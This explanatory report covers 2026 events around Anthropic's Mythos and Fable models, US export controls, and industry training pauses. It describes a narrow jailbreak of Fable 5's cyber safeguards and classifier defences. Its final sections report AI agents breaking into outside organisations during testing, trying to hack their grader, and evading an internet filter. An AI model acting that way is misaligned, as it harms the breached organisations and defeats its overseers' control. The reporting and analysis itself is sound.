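Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch of Project Glasswing. They were Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Google, Apple, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

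The reason for choosing these users is usually called "defenders first". The same skill can repair software or attack it, so it matters who gets it first. If the makers of a browser find and fix its flaws first, an attacker who gets an equally good model a year later will find fewer. A temporary restriction can therefore have a lasting benefit, and RAND's work on AI counterproliferation recommends using delay this way. OpenAI had no real equivalent in 2019, because no software patch can protect readers from fake news. The nearest thing was a program that detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but OpenAI considered it too inaccurate to use alone.

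| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feared harm | Fake news, impersonation, spam | More frequent and more destructive cyberattacks |
| Who would benefit from the delay | AI researchers and the public in general | Named organisations and the people who rely on their software |
| What outsiders could check | Text samples and a smaller model | Repaired flaws in well-known programs, and hashes for others |
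| Condition for wider release | None | Safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs |
| Time until general release | About nine months | Nine weeks, through a different model with safeguards |

Anthropic's condition improved on OpenAI's promise to discuss the matter again, because people could later ask whether Anthropic had met it. But the condition was vague, since Anthropic didn't say how many dangerous requests the safeguards would have to catch or who would judge the safeguards. The company did say it would try them first on a new model in its less powerful Opus series.

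How much a head start helps defenders depends on how fast they can use it. Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the hard part was now checking, disclosing and fixing them. It expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If maintainers could fix 200 flaws a week, the first 10,000 would take 50 weeks, which is close to the 12-month end of that range, and users would still have to install the fixes.

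Anthropic's argument for Glasswing, like OpenAI's for GPT-2, was mainly moral. It said that hospitals, banks and power grids run on this software, and that ordinary people would suffer if it failed. But Anthropic also appealed to the national interest. It called secure infrastructure a priority for democratic countries, and the new cyber capabilities "another reason" for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk only weeks earlier, so Anthropic had good reason to remind officials that it supported the United States. All eleven launch partners were American.

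### What independent tests confirmed

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview within days of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

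The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had been given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version later completed this one too.

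Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, thought the British results backed up Anthropic's claims. They support the claim that Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models, but the institute did not check the thousands of flaws in real software or express a view on whether Anthropic should have withheld the model.

Two months later, the research organisation Epoch AI looked at a wider range of evidence and separated finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it, two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploitation, and puts Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

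The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly thanks to Anthropic's free credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Aisle, a security start-up, claimed that even small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising a flaw is easier when somebody has already pointed to the right code, so Aisle's result does not show that those models would have found the flaws unaided.

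Curl, a program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already searched it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were more than hype, and that its main advantages in this area were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

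### Marketing, computing power and privileged access

Some sceptics had compared Anthropic's warning to a publicity routine that began with GPT-2. Willison, quoted in The Decoder, granted that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but expected that the caution was justified this time. The independent tests support his view, but they do not rule out that Anthropic also wanted the publicity. A company can choose its most dramatic examples even if all of them are true.

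*Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, criticises Anthropic for not reporting how often the model flagged sound code as faulty. Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but without the false-alarm rate nobody could tell how much skilled human work the discoveries had required. Four false alarms at Curl later gave a small part of the answer, and the testers at Curl and the internet company Cloudflare thought the number of false alarms fairly low. That is reassuring, but Anthropic could have published its own figure in April.

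Some also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everybody, and presented the shortage as voluntary restraint. The prices make this plausible. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, five times the standard price of Claude Opus 4.8. If the model costs that much more to run, Anthropic may have lost little by keeping it from the public.

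A shortage of capacity would explain why Anthropic limited access, but not how it chose who got it. A company that was only short of capacity could have sold access to the highest bidders instead of giving much of it away to people who maintain critical software. It would also have had no reason to block hacking requests, as Anthropic did when it made a model widely available in June. Still, that model cost 60 per cent less than Mythos Preview, so wider access coincided with a lower price. Capacity and fear of misuse may both have affected the timing, and outsiders don't have the figures to separate their effects.

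The objection about privileged access is harder to answer. Most of the launch partners were among the world's largest companies, and at least four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or announced that they would. The partners could secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors could not buy. Schneier on Security accepts that starting with the makers of the most widely used software was sensible, since fixing a browser protects everyone who uses it. But hospitals, regional banks and factories also depend on obscure programs that Mythos Preview was probably less able to examine without expert help. An attacker who knew one of these programs well could supply that help, while the specialists who might defend it had no access to the model.

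Anthropic partly addressed this objection on 2 June, when it expanded the programme by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such tools, so the programme remained very small by comparison.

A longer list would not settle who should draw it up. Anthropic was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and the people who would suffer from a mistake had no say. Schneier on Security credits the company with acting responsibly but argues that a democratic society should not leave such a choice to a private firm. In April Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Until one existed, somebody had to choose. Giving everybody access at once would also have been a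 choice, and it would have helped attackers as well as defenders. The better short-term remedy was probably the blog's recommendation to publish more data and fund access for academics and civil-society groups.

### Fable 5 and the condition for release

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it was working towards general release, but that this would need highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's cyber capabilities. It said that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" such safeguards. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, describing it as a model of the same class as Mythos that it had "made safe for general use". It released a companion model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to vetted partners.

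Fable 5's safeguards use classifiers, smaller programs that check requests for sensitive topics in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead in most cases. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that is blocked from cybersecurity tasks.

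In an interview reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, attributed the timing of the release "very much" to greater confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic staff had tried extensively to get around the classifiers. Penn conceded that the classifiers would block some harmless requests at first. According to the company, at least 95 per cent of sessions ran without any switch to Opus. This suggests that most customers would hardly notice the safeguards, but the figure does not measure how many dangerous requests got through.

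Whether Anthropic had met its condition depends on which of its statements counts as the condition. In April it had asked for progress on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and by its own account it had made that progress. It also kept to its statement that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself. On 2 June it set a higher standard, asking for safeguards both strong and precise enough to deal with a skill that has good and bad uses. Fable 5 avoided much of that problem by withholding the skill from ordinary users, so a programmer with a legitimate security question was quite likely to get the weaker model's answer.

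The two June announcements are consistent if the first was about giving everybody Mythos-level hacking skills and the second about giving them Mythos-level skills in everything else. Few readers of the first would have guessed this, and Anthropic, about to launch a new model, must have been testing its safeguards for some time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic took less than three months to go from treating no existing safeguards as sufficient to offering a public version.

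Anthropic had a commercial reason to hurry. Nolan notes that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch, and a powerful new product would presumably interest investors. The company had probably been preparing the release for longer than that, so the filing does not explain the whole decision. But Anthropic both wrote the condition and judged whether it had been met, at a time when a favourable judgement was worth a lot of money.

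The defenders kept their head start only as far as the safeguards held, since a user who got past them would have a model comparable to the one Anthropic had restricted in April. The US government was soon worried enough about foreign users to cut off their access to both new models. In September, OpenAI limited the hacking abilities of its GPT-6 Astra. In October, Anthropic divided its programme for security professionals into three tiers, and applicants had to qualify for access to more of the skills it still withheld from everyone else.

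## The US order that cut off foreign access to two Claude models, 2026

In late April 2026, about 50 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic kept from the public because of its hacking skills. Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more access, and the White House told the company it disagreed. Lowenkron and Anderson, in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, attribute this to an administration official who declined to be named.

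According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials objected because they feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency was one of the model's users.

These reasons call for different remedies. If the problem was computing power, Anthropic could buy more or put government users first. If it was misuse, the list had to stay short however many chips the company owned. Officials had some evidence for the fear of misuse, because a few unauthorised people had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The short list had not prevented this, but each new organisation is another place from which access can leak. The computing reason is a narrow national-interest justification, because it protects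 the government's own access but doesn't help a power company or hospital that has to wait.

Anthropic publicly answered only the second reason. Its spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The objection evidently did not hold for long, since the expansion Anthropic announced on 2 June was about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed.

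The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI the same day. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that President Trump had delayed an earlier version because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, and that the final text ruled out mandatory licensing. Developers could voluntarily show the government their models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

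### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted companion, Mythos 5, on 9 June. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. Amazon's warning is more believable than a rival's would have been because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose by giving it.

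Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early that Friday trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m.

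Lutnick used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce had often sent such letters to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains. This one covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick cited two legal powers:

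- A regulation lets the department require a licence if an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert said Commerce had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report.

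The order applied the same restrictions to Canadian civilians as to Russian intelligence officers, even though the regulation names countries of concern. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the Commerce Department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for everyone abroad.

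It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security told companies that remote use of software was not an export.

The department could reply that foreigners can use a model's answers to copy it, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* tests this reply against the rules for ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version that customers run, but the rules do not count showing the compiled version to a foreigner in America as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of copying should matter more for a model. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

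### Why Americans lost access too

US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore had to know the nationality of every user, including those in the United States, and had no reliable way to check this in real time.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many customers build Claude into their own software, and requests arrive from sales tools, coding programs and automated agents. Checking passports at login would therefore not have been enough to comply with the order. If an insurer in Ohio used Fable 5 to check its claims software, a question from an Indian engineer on a temporary visa would need a licence but the same question from an American colleague would not, and Anthropic could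 not tell the two apart. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties for any breach, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

The order formally restricted only foreigners, but it led to a complete recall. Officials had asked for a recall earlier that day, so they were probably not disappointed. But a nationality rule was poorly suited to the danger they described, because if a jailbreak gave users dangerous hacking tools, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one.

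### The reasons officials gave

The department published neither the letter nor an explanation, but reporters obtained copies of the letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, found that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters highlighted his reference to military intelligence in China and Russia. The two accounts are consistent if the letter named a danger but gave no evidence of it.

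Other reasons reached the public through the press and social media. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quote unnamed officials. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) covers a post by David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's AI chief, along with a report by the news site Semafor. The reasons point to quite different remedies:

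| Reason | Who gave it | What would deal with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The models might reach foreign military intelligence | Lutnick, in the letter | He did not say |
| Anthropic refused to fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model | Sacks, on X | A fix by Anthropic |
| The government had not yet hardened its own systems | An unnamed official, to Axios | A few weeks of work by the government |
| Anthropic's "recklessness" had damaged trust | An unnamed official, to Fox Business | Better relations |
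| A China-linked group may have got into Mythos | An unnamed source, to Semafor | Finding and closing the leak |

All of these could be true. But Sacks wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", whereas the official who spoke of hardening left the next step to the government. Customers waiting for Fable 5 to return could not tell which side had to act. Anthropic's side denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and a spokesperson said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when it discussed the jailbreak.

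Retaliation is the obvious alternative explanation, because Anthropic was still suing the Pentagon for blacklisting it. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute. Just Security observes that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other models posed it too. Some evidence supports Sacks. The order hurt the administration's own policy of spreading American AI abroad, and the government would have had less reason to accept that if it wasn't really alarmed. But Anthropic and its customers suffered most of the immediate harm.

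### Anthropic's answer and the withdrawal

Anthropic complied the same evening but disputed the facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the technique had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills. Anthropic argued that if narrow jailbreaks justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

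The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did not claim a right to decide for itself, though it had claimed one with the Pentagon.

By the end of June, Anthropic had tested its factual claim. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found according to Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi is a Chinese model, so if these results are right, the order did not keep this particular ability from Chinese spies. The results do not rule out that the technique could work beyond Amazon's examples. Fox Business reported that the testers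 had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, which Anthropic denies.

Amazon's report could settle the disagreement. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert to have read it, and she called the order misguided. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a referee chosen by both sides. But more than 80 other security executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the restrictions by 14 June.

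On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff to access Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he cited "significant progress" and reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

Frenkel and Swanson quote his stated reason, that Anthropic had taken steps with the government "to address the risks". One step was to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) lists commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how Anthropic releases later models. Anthropic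 also promised officials earlier access to important new models and computing power for testing them.

The promises have little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to use in June, though they may be good policy. A government that wanted such promises could have used the order as leverage, however large or small the original danger was. Nothing published shows that this was the motive. But because Lutnick gave both kinds of reason together, outsiders could not tell which one had decided the matter. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

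### Judging a danger without the evidence

Officials had a legitimate reason to keep some of the evidence secret, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would show others how to carry it out. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to decide whether to trust the officials.

Suppose three readers start out thinking that the danger is as likely to be serious as trivial, and that officials would issue such an order in 90 per cent of serious cases. They disagree about how often officials would also issue one in trivial cases, through haste or hostility. The first reader thinks 30 per cent, so the order should raise her estimate of a serious danger from 50 to 75 per cent. The second, who has followed the Pentagon dispute, thinks 60 per cent, so his estimate should rise only to 60. The third thinks 90 per cent, so the order should not change his estimate at all. Without an explanation for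 the order, the readers' conclusions depend mostly on their existing opinions of the administration. Published evidence could have brought their estimates closer together.

American citizens could read the leaked wording, compare it with an executive order that ruled out licensing, and follow the lawsuit, but they had no way to check the danger. Their representatives didn't get much further at first. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces twelve questions that two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick on 18 June. They asked for the factual basis of the order, whether other public models had the same ability, and who could decide to restore access. They also offered to hear the answers in a classified session, which would have addressed the concern about publishing a jailbreak.

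In July, Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". According to S&P Global (2026), he attributed the assessment of models to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards in place on 12 June and the new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler and Anthropic could both be right if strong safeguards still left an unacceptable risk, or if CAISI formed its view of the safeguards only later, but an outsider would need CAISI's findings to know whether either was the case.

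Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that the law did not require them to. Such a review would have made the secret evidence easier to trust, because several agencies with different interests would each have had some reason to object to a weak case.

Once Anthropic had described the technique, any security professional could judge whether asking a model to fix code was unusual, and many evidently thought it was routine. But customers could not find out how long the order would last or whether a competitor's model would be next. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using, and warned that more such blocks would probably follow.

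The government could have kept the details of the jailbreak secret and still published its standard for how much ability a jailbreak must add, compared with other public models, before the government steps in. After the order, Anthropic proposed a scale for measuring this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, and how easy it is to use and to find. A company that has just suffered a recall has an interest in a demanding standard, but even with a strict one, customers and allies would have known what the argument was about.

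### Allies and the case for building their own

An allied government has its own testers and intelligence services, so it may be able to check more than a citizen can. Britain was in the best position to do so. Anthropic says the country's AI Security Institute had spent time before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. British users lost access along with everyone else, which suggests that an ally's knowledge of the model had little influence on the US decision. When Trump later discussed allies and AI with Axios, he criticised Britain for leaving North Sea energy untapped.

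Japan's government tried to offer reassurance about the suspension. Its ministries and some of the country's banks were already using Mythos. At a press conference on 16 June, a reporter asked the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, about the suspension's effect and mentioned her post on X saying that the understanding between the Japanese and American finance ministries had not changed (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026).

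The European Commission criticised the order. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said such models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). The next day Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). She had used almost the same words in January 2025 to criticise American limits on chip exports to some EU countries. The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off, and Brussels had to negotiate with the White House to get access back.

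The United Arab Emirates wants American technology, and Omran Sharaf, one of its assistant foreign ministers, accepted controls in principle. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, he asks that trusted partners help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

Other governments concluded that they needed alternatives. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that four days after the order, the French prime minister announced that France would adopt a model based on the technology of Mistral, a French developer. In France and the Netherlands, politicians who agree on little else called for AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to run essential AI without another country's permission. The EU had launched its own AI sovereignty programme earlier in June, so the order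 strengthened an existing policy.

The argument for sovereignty is that a foreign government can go back on a promise of access at any time. A tax office or hospital may be better off with a weaker model that nobody can switch off than with a stronger one that could suddenly become unavailable. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* notes that European developers have fallen behind and that the continent is short of large data centres and the power stations to run them. This lag matters most in cybersecurity, where a defender may face an attacker with a better model.

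Governments can also control a model they didn't build by downloading one whose weights are public and running it on their own machines. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Axios that Chinese models of this kind would make an attractive back-up for some purposes. That would be awkward for an administration that wants the world to use American AI. Dean Ball, who once advised the administration on AI, says in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order made the strategy behind its export programme irrelevant. Leicht doubted that this would worry Washington much, because no other country was close to matching America's data centres and chips.

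Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that the administration was dealing with security concerns "that affect both the United States and our allies", and added that Trump was committed to American technological dominance. Desai could well be right that the concerns affect allies too. If Fable 5 had really given hackers the abilities of Mythos, they could have attacked a hospital in Lyon as easily as one in Ohio, and the shutdown would have protected both.

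The way the government restored access makes the reply less convincing. On 26 June it approved a set of American organisations for Mythos 5, while allied banks and agencies that had used such models for defence kept waiting. American firms may have been easier and faster to vet. But if the policy was meant to protect allies, the first list would presumably have included at least a few of their defenders. The talk of dominance also weakened the reply, because it signalled to allies that their dependence was part of the plan.

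### GPT-5.6 and the rules since July

OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The government limited the GPT-5.6 release too, but without an order. OpenAI had shown officials the model beforehand and, at their request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. The company called this a "short-term step" and the best route to wider release within weeks. It also said that such government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios.

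OpenAI said it accepted the delay to get a quicker general release. It did not say that GPT-5.6 was too dangerous for other customers. The delay counts against the theory that the administration was only retaliating against Anthropic, because OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February and still had to wait. The administration did treat OpenAI more gently, perhaps because OpenAI had asked first or had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

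A request is even harder for outsiders to examine than a secret letter. It cites no statute that a judge could interpret, and a customer left off the list would struggle to find anything to challenge in court. The company also has to explain a delay that the government wanted.

Withdrawing the June letter ended the licence requirement but did not settle whether using a model is an export. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Under the executive order, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose early users. Kessler told Congress in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases, and that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

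The bureau's November rule on rented chips also covers remote use, but its limit applies to companies headquartered in China, a much narrower group than all foreigners.

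## Pauses and delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, July to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their own work several times in the second half of 2026, although no government ordered them to. OpenAI did so after accidents and disappointing tests. Anthropic also paused some training after accidents in the summer, but in November it announced a longer delay and said that no accident had prompted it. Amodei defended this delay by arguing that the whole industry should slow down but not stop.

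The accidents happened while developers were testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents got into other organisations' computer systems. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, which distributes AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. In September, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google admitted that Gemini had hacked three companies in May. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two more cases at OpenAI, including a breach of an Australian government health portal. The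 damage was small, but the Hugging Face attack alarmed people because the agents had worked as a group and tried to hack the program grading them.

### OpenAI's pauses and its two Astra models

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. This training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, so a badly designed task can teach it to cheat. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

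On 1 September, OpenAI rated the hacking ability of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, "Critical", the highest level in its safety policy and one that none of its models had reached before. Two days later it began releasing Astra with restrictions. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full abilities. Anthropic had divided Fable 5 from Mythos 5 in much the same way in June. A developer loses fewer sales this way than by withholding the whole model, because most customers never wanted the restricted abilities. But attackers can learn from the rating what they would gain by getting past the filters.

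On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this incident triggered the pause, while the Associated Press connected the pause to earlier cases in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

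A few days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set for it, and the company explained that it "didn't quite meet the bar". KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised the concerns.

This was a "not ready yet" justification, so OpenAI can release a better-behaved successor without contradicting itself. It is more believable than most because OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product and admitted an embarrassing fault in it. But the phrase does not specify the standard or how far the model fell short of it. If a later version passes, outsiders will not know whether OpenAI improved the model or changed the standard.

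### Amodei's first essay

Anthropic also paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents it disclosed in July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Then, on 12 September, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. He wrote that this had made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's 2023 policy had used damage on that scale as an example of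 a catastrophe.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access", so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with governments' help where competition law stood in the way.
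3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* adds that the evaluators could publish their findings independently, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

Amodei had been much more pessimistic in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", since authoritarian countries would keep going if democratic ones slowed. In September he explained that he had thought little of the 2023 calls for a pause because researchers then had no good use for the extra time. Studying the dangers of such weak models, he said, was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and hack computers, so safety researchers can learn a great deal from them. That makes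 extra time more valuable than it was in 2023, but it does not answer his January objection, because it gives China no reason to wait.

His title echoed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI workers to the US government. According to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories wanted the government to help pace AI development, so many of them presumably doubted that their employers could do it alone. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

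Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected it, as the next section describes. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI announced a new model minutes later. "We called for pacing, not pausing," an Anthropic executive told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary. The answer is fair, but a promise of "pacing" is hard to break because any release schedule is slower than some other schedule.

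### What Anthropic delayed in November

Amodei announced a more definite sacrifice on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

The announcement covered several restrictions, and some reporters treated them as one. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) both describe the six weeks as a release delay. But Johnson also quotes Amodei's passage about releases, which concerns a separate decision with its own reason and no date. CNN's report, carried by Scripps News, describes the two decisions separately.

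| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason it gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining of the next model | Until January, or longer if progress on safety is too slow | To protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model further and strengthened its controls | The tests and controls were unfinished |
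| Use of each new frontier model in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training | To give people time to study the model first |

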